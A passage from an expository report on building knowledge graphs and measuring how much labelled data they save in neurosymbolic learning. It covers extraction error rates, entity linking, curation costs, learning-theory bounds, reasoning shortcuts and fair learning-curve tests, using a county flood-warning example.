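Public graphs also contain errors. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that about 75% of headquarters locations were out of date in an audit of obscure Wikidata facts against Wikipedia and primary sources. Wikidata still placed Roku in Los Gatos, though the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. Sculpture entries often listed the foundry that cast the bronze as the "creator". Better-known facts are probably more accurate, since more people look at them. Sources can also disagree without any sign of which is right. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example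 of Dakar's elevation, which is 22 metres in a Wikipedia table and 10 metres in Wikidata, a difference that would matter to anyone predicting floods.

### Writing the ontology

The builders next decide which kinds of things and relations to allow. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* fixed six kinds of things and 40 relations in advance for a graph drawn from one neuroscience textbook. If there are too few relations, the graph records different facts under the same name. For example, if "connects" covers both roads and footpaths, the graph will contain a route to St Anne that ambulances can't use. Having too many relations leads people to record the same fact in different ways, and a rule written for one version won't apply to the other.

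Language models can help, though the evidence on how much is mixed. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the models write worse ontologies than people do, though sometimes better ones than novice engineers. They do best on subjects that people have already documented thoroughly. When researchers gave them well-structured gibberish, they could not organise it. On the different task of judging entries for an existing scheme of categories, *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.97 for a language model and 0.68 for human annotators. Reading the model's reasons also cut expert review to about a minute per disputed item. It is therefore sensible to have people draft the ontology and a model apply it.

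### Extracting the triples

Importing triples from a well-kept database is the easy part of building a graph. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), a program loaded the 8,481 properties of a graph of business software services without manual work, and an independent check found no import errors. But the graph improved the search for the right service only through 45 links between business activities and data, and a person had to write those. A researcher who knew the material took 205 minutes to rewrite 12 of them, about 17 minutes each. A language model asked to write the links proposed 53, of which 42 were right, and missed three.

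Extraction from text is harder, even for people. *Crowdsourcing and curation* puts agreement among expert curators who extract facts from biomedical papers at 90% precision and 70% recall. If one expert's triples are the standard, 90% of another expert's triples are correct (precision), and they include 70% of the triples in the standard (recall).

The best production figures for language models come from Apple. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts facts from Wikipedia pages. The model's raw output was 91% correct. Precision rose to 98.8% after a second model checked each fact against the source text and a further step ranked competing values. At that rate, some 228,000 of 19 million facts are still wrong. Errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several facts. If a warning rests on two triples and errors are independent, both triples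 are correct 83% of the time at the raw rate and about 98% of the time after checking.

In the textbook project, a small model extracted triples from denser material. Two other models checked 8,000 extracted triples and rejected 1,843 of them, or 23%. Either checker could reject a triple on its own, so some of the rejected ones were probably correct.

These figures measure wrong triples, but missing links can do as much harm. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had seven models extract triples from 17 papers on children's mental well-being, without a fixed ontology. Another model, which had agreed with human experts on 81% of a test sample, scored the triples' accuracy between 3.98 and 4.83 out of 5. But in the part of the collection where the team measured connections, the largest connected piece of each graph held between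 0.4% and 16% of its nodes. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy and the most fragmented graph. In the control room, one report might refer to "Route 9" and another to "the hospital road". Both triples would be true, but no chain would run from the bridge to St Anne. A second pass that split compound nodes and added broader concepts raised the largest piece's share to between 2% and 73%. Chen and colleagues warn that false links also make a graph look better connected.

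Many such breaks start with a wrong name. Cai and O'Connor (2025), in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, extracted club memberships from scanned social registers, which are directories of elite families, and sorted a sample of the wrong links by hand. In the Denver register, 67% of the sampled errors came from a small misspelling, which gives the same club a second node. In the Tennessee register, 49% pointed to some other name already in the graph. The models are now old, but the relation between their accuracy and the damage to the graph is still useful. Where F1 was above 0.92, most measurements made on the extracted graph were within 8% of the true value. The worst exception was the number of disconnected pieces, which was 47% too high on average.

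Extraction systems get relations wrong more often than names, according to *KGCQual* (2026), which found relations to be the main weakness of every system it tested. For example, a system can read that Route 9 "passes" St Anne and produce a triple in which Route 9 is the only access to St Anne.

### Linking names to nodes

Entity linking happens when a new triple must be attached to the right node, and again when a message comes in. A typical program first searches the graph for candidates and then chooses among them. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods, each passing 16 candidates to a language model. The best combination reached an average F1 of 88.5 out of 100 across nine datasets. Plain keyword search, which needs no training even when the graph changes, reached 86.3 with the same model.

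Scores differed widely between easy and hard names, which the average doesn't show. The best combination scored 97.8 on distinctive names and 83.8 on names shared with something more famous. In reports of football matches, the model often linked "England" to the country, even when the national team was on the list. Similarly, a model could link messages about the bridge to a village called Mill Bridge, and the warning would go to the wrong place or nowhere.

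The right answer was missing from the candidate list in 4.9% to 12.1% of cases, depending on the search method. The best-scoring model detected this only 29% to 45% of the time, and otherwise usually picked a wrong candidate. Builders should therefore measure how often the linker declines to answer when it should, as well as how often it is right.

Error rates on one collection of names are a poor guide to error rates on another. *BioELX* (2026) counted how often the same wording stood for different medical concepts within a test set, and found shares of 30.9%, 16.7% and 0.7% in three sets. The county can make the same count on its own place names before choosing a linker.

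### Checking the graph and keeping it current

The ontology catches a triple in which a hospital carries a road, but it can't catch (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 12), which is false but possible. Somebody has to check a sample to find such errors. Apple's team audits about 2,000 random triples a week, and the system must maintain at least 95% precision to remain in use. A sample of existing triples can't reveal missing ones, so the builders also need to rerun the competency questions and look for empty answers.

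A fact can also be right when checked and wrong a month later. Khorshidi and colleagues found that facts appeared on Wikipedia an average of 69 days earlier than on Wikidata, so their system rechecks the facts about a subject when its page is edited. The county could use road-closure orders in the same way. A single expiry date for all facts works badly. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient's record in which every fact loses value at the same 90-day rate. Blood-pressure readings about 100 days old then rank above a 160-day-old genetic result that is still true. The county's graph would similarly need to expire a Route 9 closure, which may last a day, much sooner than the location of the bridge, which will stay the same for decades.

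Stale facts are hard for a dispatcher to spot because the warning comes with a complete chain of triples, all of which used to be true.

### What builders have reported spending

Published cost figures are scarce, and hardly any cover both construction and upkeep. *How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) is one of the few attempts to estimate these costs. The best-known figure is for Cyc, a graph that a small group of experts wrote by hand. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) puts its cost at 120 million dollars, or 2 to 6 dollars per statement.

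Biologists have the best records of manual curation. *Crowdsourcing and curation* gives 15 to 20 minutes as the typical time to extract facts from one abstract, and 5.5 minutes in a highly optimised project. At 30 dollars an hour, that is 2.75 to 10 dollars per paper, excluding training and software. The work goes faster when the facts are of one kind. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* covered 88,000 articles, and in its pilot curators needed 4.2 minutes per article instead of the usual 20 or so, because the articles dealt mostly with chemicals and diseases. Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated a much higher cost of 219 dollars per article over five years for EcoCyc, a database on the bacterium *E. coli*. He considers this small because it is 0.088% of the cost of the research behind the article.

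Machine extraction is cheap by comparison. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports 72 euros in model fees for 51 million characters of text. *UniGFM-RAG* (2026) reports using about 4.8 million tokens (word fragments) per 1,000 documents. *BizSage* (2026) reports spending about 7,300 dollars on a collection of business research that reaches back to the 1920s, which would pay for some 240 curator hours at the rate above. Its developers rejected a smaller model because that model's errors compounded when the program merged nodes. None of these figures includes the cost of having people check the result.

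The most complete comparison comes from the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, whose designers need to know whether an electronic component has already passed the required tests. *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain* (De Santis, Balduini and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effort for three methods: manual search, a language model that reads the most similar records, and a graph laid over the company's two databases. The table applies these estimates to different numbers of components, assuming eight-hour working days.

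| Method | Set-up | Work per component | 200 components | 1,000 components | 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual search | none | 40 min | 17 days | 83 days | 833 days |
| Language model with text retrieval | 10 days | 15 min | 16 days | 41 days | 323 days |
| Graph | 60 days | 5 min | 62 days | 70 days | 164 days |

The graph overtakes manual search at about 820 components and text retrieval at about 2,400. De Santis and colleagues expect the threshold for text retrieval to rise as language models improve. Cleaning the data took longer than designing the graph. A language model proposed 50 rules for merging variants of manufacturers' names, and experts corrected nine of them in a two-hour workshop. Manual cleaning would have taken days. The estimates leave out computing costs and later upkeep.

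### When the graph pays for itself in labels

Thales saved search time, whereas a hybrid is supposed to save labels. Part of the human effort therefore moves from labelling to knowledge engineering, which means choosing questions, writing the ontology and checking triples. The two kinds of work need different people. A clerk can label flood messages after a short briefing, but building the graph takes somebody who knows the roads and usually somebody who knows ontologies.

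All the numbers in the following calculation are invented. Suppose the control room's graph takes 300 hours to build, and a person can label 120 messages an hour. In the same 300 hours, that person could label

300 × 120 = 36,000 messages

If the county uses the graph for only one task, the graph must save 36,000 labels to make up for the work of building it. It can't save more labels than the network would have needed without it. If the network alone reaches the required accuracy with 5,000 labeled messages, the graph will never save enough labels, and the county should build it only for the facts it contains, such as the one about Route 9.

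Reuse spreads the 300 hours over several tasks, though each new task needs some additions. The saving required from each task is

labels per hour × (building hours ÷ number of tasks + extra hours per task)

Suppose the same graph of roads, bridges and hospitals is also used for power-cut warnings, ambulance routing and two other tasks, and each of the five tasks needs 40 extra hours. With a 60-hour share of the work on the graph, each task must then save 120 × (60 + 40) = 12,000 labels. Adding more tasks lowers this figure, but never below 120 × 40 = 4,800. Reuse helps only if the tasks need the same facts, so a graph of welding rules would not help here. Upkeep of five hours a week comes to 260 hours a year, which adds 31,200 labels to the total the tasks must save each year the graph is in use.

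The speed of labelling matters just as much. If the examples were medical scans and a specialist could label only six an hour, the 300 hours spent building the graph would be enough to label 1,800 scans, and the graph might well save that much labelling on a single task.

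## Why a graph can reduce the labelled data needed

A graph can reduce the labelled data needed in three ways. Its rules can exclude wrong hypotheses (candidate mappings from inputs to answers). Its links between classes can let a network recognise a class that has no examples by using related classes that do. Its rules can also provide a training signal from data that nobody has labelled directly. Learning theory can quantify some of these savings, but under assumptions that real networks and real counties seldom meet.

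### Excluding wrong hypotheses

Suppose the control room wants to predict which of the county's 20 bridges have to close in a flood. High bridges stay open and low ones close, so a hypothesis is a list of 20 yes-or-no answers, one for each bridge. There are 2^20 such lists, about a million. A labelled example records whether one bridge closed in a past flood. Training looks for a list that agrees with every example.

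A bad list can agree with the examples by luck. Call a list bad if it is wrong about more than a share ε of future floods. It then agrees with one example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) adds up these chances over the whole set H of hypotheses, so the probability that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Keeping this below a small number δ requires

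m ≥ (ln |H| + ln 1/δ) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a set of 2^20 hypotheses needs 338 labelled examples. If the graph stores the heights of ten bridges, and a rule states which heights stay clear of the water, the two together settle ten of the answers. That leaves 2^10 = 1,024 hypotheses, which need 199 examples. Excluding 99.9% of the hypotheses therefore reduces the number of labels needed by about 41%.

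The saving in labels is much smaller than the reduction in hypotheses because the number of labels needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Each halving of the set saves about 14 labels, whether it starts with a thousand hypotheses or a billion. The ten bridge heights save 139 labels in total, which a clerk labelling 120 messages an hour would produce in about 70 minutes.

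### What the bound assumes

The formula requires a finite set of hypotheses that contains the right one, and a learner that fits every example. The examples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the later cases. Flood data violate several of these conditions. Bridge closures are not independent, because one storm closes many bridges at once, and the distribution changes when new flood defences alter which bridges are at risk.

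If a bridge closes in some floods and stays open in others, no list is right every time. For that case, the class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the number of examples needed as 2 × ln(2|H|/δ) / ε². This rises to 14,042 without the heights and 8,497 with them. The heights save almost the same percentage as before, 39%, but that is now about 5,500 labels.

*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that the number of examples given by the original formula is enough to keep the error within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Fewer examples may also be enough, so subtracting one such number from another doesn't give the number of labels saved. If all 20 bridges flood equally often, a learner that remembers which ones closed needs only 77 examples, or 64 once the graph supplies the answers for ten of them. The real saving is then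 17%, well short of 41%.

The formula is even looser for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives a figure of about 444 million examples, yet networks of that size learn useful tasks from thousands. The formula shows that knowledge can reduce the number of labels needed, but it is too loose to estimate how many a system will need.

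*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an analysis closer to practice. It measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, because a set that can fit anything needs more examples to identify the right classifier. A constraint loss confines training to classifiers that rarely break the rule, and unlabelled messages are enough to identify this smaller set. The gain is larger when fewer classifiers come close to obeying the rule, and it can be small. In the paper's example of a simple linear classifier, a rule excludes one possible label outright. With ten labels, that lowers the bound on how well the classifiers can fit random labels by at most 3%.

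### Borrowing from related classes

A person who has never seen an okapi can pick one out of a set of photographs after reading that it is a zebra-striped, four-legged animal with a brown torso and a deer-like face. Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018) use this example in *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs* to introduce a system that does something similar with a graph. Researchers call this task zero-shot learning.

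An ordinary image network turns a photograph into a list of features, then multiplies that list by a list of weights for each class to get the class's score. It normally learns the weights from labelled photographs. Wang, Ye and Gupta put all the classes into a graph, including those without photographs, and gave each node the word embedding of its name. They trained a graph neural network to output the known weights of the classes that had photographs. The same network could then produce weights for a class without photographs, such as the okapi, from its word embedding and its neighbours in the graph.

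They tested this on 88 classes with no training photographs. The right class came first for 9.1% of the images and among the first ten for 47.9%. The best results from a method that used word embeddings but no graph were 7.0% and 20.5%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the right class was among the first ten for 62.4% of the images, against 43.7% for the best earlier method.

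The approach reduces only the labelled data needed for the new class. The system still needed up to 310,000 photographs of 616 other classes, so the approach helps only where related classes already have plenty of labelled data. The links must also reflect meaningful relationships. The researchers limited paths to seven links because longer ones joined things as unrelated as a jeep and a deer.

A graph is only one source of such relations. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graphs*, compare it with lists of attributes, which are accurate but need people to write them, and with text descriptions, which are easy to find but noisy. They say graphs express richer relations than either. They also distinguish tests with only new classes from tests that mix new and familiar ones. A control room that adds the class "burst water main" faces the mixed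 version, because incoming messages aren't marked as belonging to a new class. The network has to tell burst mains from floods, for which it has thousands of examples.

### Getting a signal from unlabelled data

For an unlabelled message, the constraint loss can only show that an answer breaks a rule. A rule provides more information when the county has another record, such as a road log. Suppose the log shows that Route 9 closed one night, and a photograph from that night shows a flooded bridge that nobody identified. If the graph lists two bridges on Route 9, Mill Bridge and Ash Bridge, the rule cuts 20 candidates to two. Researchers call such indirect or incomplete labels weak supervision.

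In *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, Upreti and Belle (2025) give the example of learning to recognise digits from their sums, where a picture of a 2 and a picture of a 3 are labelled only with the sum, 5. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5, so one example doesn't identify the digits, and the network has to find digit labels that fit many sums at once.

The number of possible label combinations can grow exponentially with the number of inputs a rule combines. Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026) prune these combinations in *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* by assuming that inputs with similar embeddings probably share a label. For example, if the digits in two pictures sum to 8, nine pairs are possible. If the first picture closely resembles one from a pair that sums to 2, the assumption limits it to 0, 1 or 2, which leaves three pairs. Across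 16 benchmarks, the pruning improved the performance of Scallop, the rule toolkit, by up to 48%.

With weak supervision, a network can also learn some classes much better than others. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies large differences in error between classes when the training labels give only the result of a rule. Average accuracy may therefore be good even if the network hardly ever recognises one bridge.

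### When final answers are enough

Some rules leave an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. If the only record is the log for Route 9, a network could swap the names of Mill Bridge and Ash Bridge in every photograph and still get every prediction about the road right.

He and Li (2025) turn this into a test in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Their "concepts" are the things the network must recognise, such as digits or bridges. They assume that the network already groups inputs by concept, for example because it was trained earlier on unlabelled images. It must still learn which concept each group represents, that is, the naming of the groups. Each training example, with its final answer, restricts the possible namings. The concepts are learnable if and only if exactly one naming fits the rules and all the answers.

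Labels that give only the sum of two pictured digits are enough to identify each digit. Two pictures that sum to 0 must both be zeros, a picture that sums to 1 with a zero must be a 1, and so on up to 9. Labels that give only whether two binary digits differ are not enough, because swapping 0 and 1 changes none of the answers.

For a task that passes, He and Li prove that the concept error is at most ε if the number of examples N satisfies

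N > ln(|B|/ε) / κ

where B is the set of possible concept combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. The proof works by making it likely that every combination turns up at least once. For two digits there are 100 combinations. If all are equally common and ε is 0.05, 761 sums are enough. If the rarest appears once in a thousand examples, the number rises to 7,601.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about grouping. If the network has sorted the pictures into ten clean groups, a person could name all the groups with ten labels. Learning from sums is still worthwhile when the sums are already recorded and free to use, but the 761 isn't evidence of a saving over direct labelling.

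When several namings fit, an error can remain even with unlimited data. He and Li show that the average error is at most d/L, where L is the number of concepts and d is the number whose names differ between the namings that fit. With 20 bridges and an ambiguity between two of them, the bound is 2/20, or 10%. The number of namings that fit matters less than the number of concepts they differ on. If the network gets only the last digit of each sum, two namings fit, but the wrong one shifts every digit by five, so they differ on all ten digits and the bound is 100%. If it gets the remainder after division by 8, four namings fit, but they differ on only four digits, so the bound is 40%. The proof doesn't account for how often each concept occurs. If most photographs show Mill Bridge, confusing it with Ash Bridge could affect far more than 10% of them.

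On a driving task with 21 concepts, such as obstacles on the road, He and Li found 74,240 namings that fit the rules, with a disagreement of 15. DeepProbLog, a system trained on this task, chose the right driving actions 45% of the time and identified none of the concepts correctly. Such cases are called reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this weakness low knowledge complexity, meaning that many combinations of concepts lead to the same label.

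A second task that uses the same concepts can remove the ambiguity. He and Li trained a network on remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Neither task alone can identify any of the ten digits, but together they identify all of them. Remainders after division by 2 and 3 still leave eight digits ambiguous. The county could use the same method if Ash Bridge also carries the railway, because the log of train delays would then show which bridge is which. This is a reason to choose rules that help tell concepts apart, even if they add little to the warnings.

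### When added knowledge makes learning harder

The bound treats all hypotheses alike, but training reaches some far more often than others. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, therefore ask how likely training is to end at the right hypothesis. Suppose 10% of runs end at the right one, and half of all runs, including those, end at a hypothesis that obeys a certain rule. If adding the rule removes the other half and changes nothing else, the chance of success doubles to 20%.

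They also assume that networks tend to learn simple mappings. If so, a rule helps most when it excludes simple wrong ones, such as "every message that mentions a bridge reports a flood". Excluding complicated mappings that training would never have reached does not reduce the labelled data needed, even if they make up 99.9% of the set and excluding them counts as about ten halvings in the bound.

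The doubling depends on the rule leaving the rest of training unchanged, but adding a term to the loss changes the direction of every training step. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that added knowledge can change the shape of the loss "in unpredictable and complicated ways", making the right mapping less likely in practice.

The rule that exactly one label applies to each message shows how this could happen. The constraint loss falls to zero if the network labels every message "no incident". Early in training, when the network can barely tell messages apart, the penalty may push it towards that answer before the few labelled floods have any effect. Training has then settled on a wrong mapping that obeys the rule, even if the correct mapping obeys it too. The two researchers offer their formula as a guide for designing better training methods and don't claim that present methods satisfy it.

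### Wrong, irrelevant and redundant knowledge

If the knowledge is wrong, it can exclude the right hypothesis. Suppose the graph has the wrong height for two of the ten bridges, and the system treats those answers as settled. It will always be wrong about both. If all bridges flood equally often, that is a 10% error, so the system can't reach the 5% target however many labels the county collects.

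A penalty carries less risk. Wang, He and colleagues show that, in the long run, it adds at most λ × (V₀ − V₁) to the error, where λ is the weight of the rule, V₀ is how often the most accurate classifier breaks it, and V₁ is the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. If V₀ is 4%, V₁ is zero and λ is 0.5, the extra error is at most two percentage points. Even a true rule can add error if the network is too limited to be accurate and follow the rule at the same time.

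According to the same analysis, rules applied to the network's outputs can reduce the error only if the network breaks them more often than the true answers do, which a builder can check. If 5% of messages really report two emergencies, enforcing a single label can help a network that gives two labels to 20% of messages, but not one that does so for 3%.

Irrelevant knowledge neither reduces nor increases the labelled data needed. For example, the fact that no building is a bridge is consistent with every hypothesis about which bridges close, so it saves no labels. Rules that the training examples already imply save no labels either. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that such rules leave learning unchanged, provided the loss reflects how far the network is from satisfying the data and the rules together.

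A pre-trained model can make a rule redundant in the same way. If 98% of training runs would have satisfied the rule anyway, adding it raises a 10% chance of success to only 10.2%. General facts that any current language model has learned are probably redundant too, so a graph is more likely to reduce the labels needed if it supplies local facts, such as the height of Mill Bridge.

Pre-training can also make a rule more useful. He and Li's result assumes a network that already groups its inputs by concept, so they used pre-trained networks in their experiments. Without that grouping, a flexible enough network can get every sum right while misreading individual digits, so the rule no longer determines the concepts.

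## Measuring how much labelled data is saved

Learning theory can explain why a knowledge graph might save labels, but it gives no usable estimate of how many, so researchers have to measure the saving. In August 2026 Chiatti and colleagues wrote that built-in knowledge can bring "substantial improvements in data efficiency compared to purely neural baselines". The size of the measured improvement depends on the choice of neural baseline and on how many labels both systems get. The improvement may also come from another part of the hybrid rather than the graph.

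### A fair test

Suppose the control room needs a system that classifies 85% of messages correctly. This test would show how many labels the graph saves:

1. Set aside test messages from floods that supply no training messages.
2. Choose several label budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 messages. Each larger set contains the smaller ones.
3. Train the network alone and the hybrid on every budget, and tune both equally hard. Tuning means trying out settings, such as the size of the network, and keeping the best.
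4. Train a current pre-trained model on the same budgets. Also try it with no labels, only instructions.
5. Run two ablations, one with the graph removed and one with a scrambled graph, which has the same nodes and relations but links them at random.
6. Repeat everything with at least five random draws of messages and different starting weights, and report the spread as well as the average.
7. Plot the learning curves and read off how many labels each system needs to reach 85%.

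The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and each is an average accuracy in per cent.

| System | 250 labels | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Labels needed for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 66 | 74 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 2,000 |
| Hybrid with the county's graph | 78 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Hybrid with a scrambled graph | 70 | 77 | 82 | 86 | 88 | about 1,700 |
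| Pre-trained model | 82 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 89 | 500 |

With the graph removed, this particular hybrid is the same as the network alone, so it has no row of its own.

Compared with the network alone, the hybrid saves 1,000 labels, or a little over eight hours of work for a clerk who labels 120 messages an hour. But the scrambled graph saves about 300 labels without containing reliable facts, perhaps because the extra layers help the network in some other way. Only the remaining 700 are due to the graph's facts about the county. The pre-trained model needs half as many labels as the hybrid. If the county can use such a model, the graph saves labels only if it improves that model too, and testing this requires another row in the table.

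### How a weaker test distorts the result

The graph gives a 12-point gain with 250 labels and none with 4,000. A test at only one of these budgets doesn't measure how many labels the graph saves, and a tester who wants an impressive result will choose the smaller budget.

With few labels, results depend heavily on which examples are drawn for training. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (Hillerström and Burghouts, 2024) tests systems trained to recognise photographs of a person next to a car. The systems learned from eight photographs with that pattern and eight without, in five runs with different random draws. The paper's own system had an F1 score of 1.0 in two runs, 0.93 in two and 0.88 in one. Popper, an older program that learns rules from examples, scored 0.82 once, 0.72 three times and 0 once, when it found no rule. The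 averages were 0.947 and 0.596, but comparing a single run of each could have shown a gap as small as 0.06 or as large as 1.0.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Someone who tries fifty settings for the hybrid and one for the network is comparing the best of fifty results with a single result. Network size can also determine whether the hybrid does better. Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis (2026), in *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity*, added a rule to the training of networks that classify ground cover in images taken from above. On one scene, the rule's effect on the F1 score ranged from −3.6 to +8.2 points across four network sizes. Labels used for tuning also count, so a system that learns from 20 labels but needs 200 more to choose its settings has used 220.

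The same researchers show that scores can be inflated when test cases resemble training cases too closely. On a scene from Botswana, the plain network's F1 score was 84 out of 100 when test pixels were scattered among the training pixels, and 49 when they came from a separate area. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so in the scattered version the network had already trained on pixels very similar to the test ones. In this case the similarity also hid much of the benefit of the rule, which added 1.5 points in the scattered version and 8.8 in the separated one. The control room would have the same problem if messages about one flood ended up in both the training and test sets.

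Unless an experiment also tests the hybrid with a scrambled graph, it cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effects of other differences, such as a larger network or longer training. Without a current pre-trained model for comparison, it measures the saving against a system that few people would build today. Most published experiments lack at least one of these controls.

### KBANN and its DNA rules

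KBANN, Towell and Shavlik's 1994 system, used hand-written rules rather than a knowledge graph. The rules became the network's units and starting weights, and training on examples then corrected them. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, from 106 example sequences. Towell and Shavlik trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* reports 8 errors for an ordinary network and 4 for KBANN.

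They also plotted learning curves, which many later researchers did not. They held back 26 sequences for testing and trained on growing portions of the other 80, with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights. KBANN came within five percentage points of its final error rate after about 15 examples. The ordinary network needed more than 50 to come that close to its own final rate.

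This comparison sets a different target for each system. KBANN's final error rate was about four points lower, so after 15 examples the system was already within about a point of the ordinary network's best result. The ordinary network needed most of the 80 examples to get there. With a common target, the saving is therefore larger than the roughly 35 labels the original comparison suggests.

The second task had 3,190 examples of splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of the DNA sequence. Its 23 rules alone classified only 61% of the examples correctly. KBANN approached its final error rate with roughly a third as many examples as the ordinary network needed to approach its own, but with the full training set KBANN's error rate was two percentage points higher. When both networks are measured against the same target error rate, the saving is smaller, and beyond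 a certain accuracy there is none.

The promoter rules came from a biologist's analysis of known promoters. If some of those were among the 106 sequences, the rules already contained part of the answers. The control room would have the same problem if it wrote its rules after reading the test messages.

### Class graphs and classes without labels

Zero-shot learning does use real knowledge graphs. For their largest test, Wang and colleagues used about 30,000 nodes from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They tested their system on three sets of new classes: about 1,500 close to the known classes in the graph, about 7,800 that reached further out, and all the remaining classes in a collection of some 21,000. The gain from the graph shrank as the number of new classes grew. They also ran an older method with two kinds of word embedding, and it performed about equally well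 with both, so the choice of embedding is unlikely to explain the gain.

A zero-shot result is one point on the learning curve, at zero labels. To work out how many labels the graph saves, a tester would have to find out how many photographs of an okapi an ordinary network needs to do as well. If five per class were enough, the graph would save about 39,000 labels for the set of 7,800 classes, but only five for the control room's one new class, "burst water main".

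In few-shot learning, each new class has a handful of labelled examples, enough for a short learning curve. By December 2021, Chen and colleagues had collected 50 papers on zero-shot and 46 on few-shot learning with knowledge graphs. In one of these papers, a network learned to forecast flight delays from tasks with long records, and a graph of airports and airlines helped transfer what it had learned to a task with a short record. The long records are labelled data too, so the approach suits an airline with years of records better than a new one.

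### DRAGON's gains on small question-answering sets

*Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining* (Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a fair test with a real knowledge graph. Its system, DRAGON, joins the language model RoBERTa to a graph neural network. Before training on any labelled questions, DRAGON trains on text passages, each paired with a matching piece of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. It learns to restore hidden words in the text and hidden links in the graph.

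The first baseline was RoBERTa with the same amount of extra training on the same text but without the graph, so extra training text alone does not explain why DRAGON did better. The second baseline was GreaseLM, which has the same structure as DRAGON but uses the graph only when it trains on the labelled questions.

The researchers tested all three systems on two benchmarks, with a tenth of the training questions and with all of them. CosmosQA asks about short passages, and PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

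| System | CosmosQA, 10% | CosmosQA, all | PIQA, 10% | PIQA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72.2 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 79.4 |
| GreaseLM | 73.0 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 79.6 |
| DRAGON | 77.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 | 81.1 |

Two points on a learning curve allow only a rough estimate. If RoBERTa's accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of questions doubles, it needs about half of the CosmosQA questions and a little over a quarter of the PIQA questions to match DRAGON trained on a tenth. DRAGON would then save roughly 80% of the labels on CosmosQA and 65% on PIQA. GreaseLM saves far less, about 20% on CosmosQA and 10% on PIQA. Most of DRAGON's saving thus came from training on the graph and text together beforehand, which took seven days on eight graphics processors.

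DRAGON also beat RoBERTa by 5.6 to 10.6 points on three benchmarks with only 3,000 to 5,000 training questions. These gains are weaker evidence about how much labelled data DRAGON saves, because the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as size.

One ablation tested how much the graph's structure contributed by turning the triples into sentences and adding them to the text. On OpenbookQA, a benchmark of science questions, RoBERTa scored 64.9%, this variant 70.1% and DRAGON 72.0%. About three quarters of DRAGON's gain over RoBERTa therefore remained without any graph structure. The ablations did not include a scrambled graph, which would have shown whether the facts had to be true.

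In medicine, the same method used a graph of medical terms with 300,000 nodes. It was 2.9 points more accurate than the best earlier biomedical language model on questions from medical licensing exams, and 1.2 and 1.6 points more accurate on two other question sets. Each test used a single training size.

### Citation links and the rule of addition

Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, tested their toolkit NeuPSL with 5% to 100% of the training labels. NeuPSL turns rules into a score for how well a set of answers fits them, and training can use that score on unlabelled examples.

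Two of the tasks were to sort scientific papers by topic, using 3,327 papers on six topics in Citeseer and 2,708 on seven in Cora. The rule was that a paper and the papers it cites usually have the same topic. The citations form a very simple knowledge graph with only one kind of link. The baseline was a graph neural network that also used the citations, so the test measures what the rule adds when the links are already available, not the value of the links themselves.

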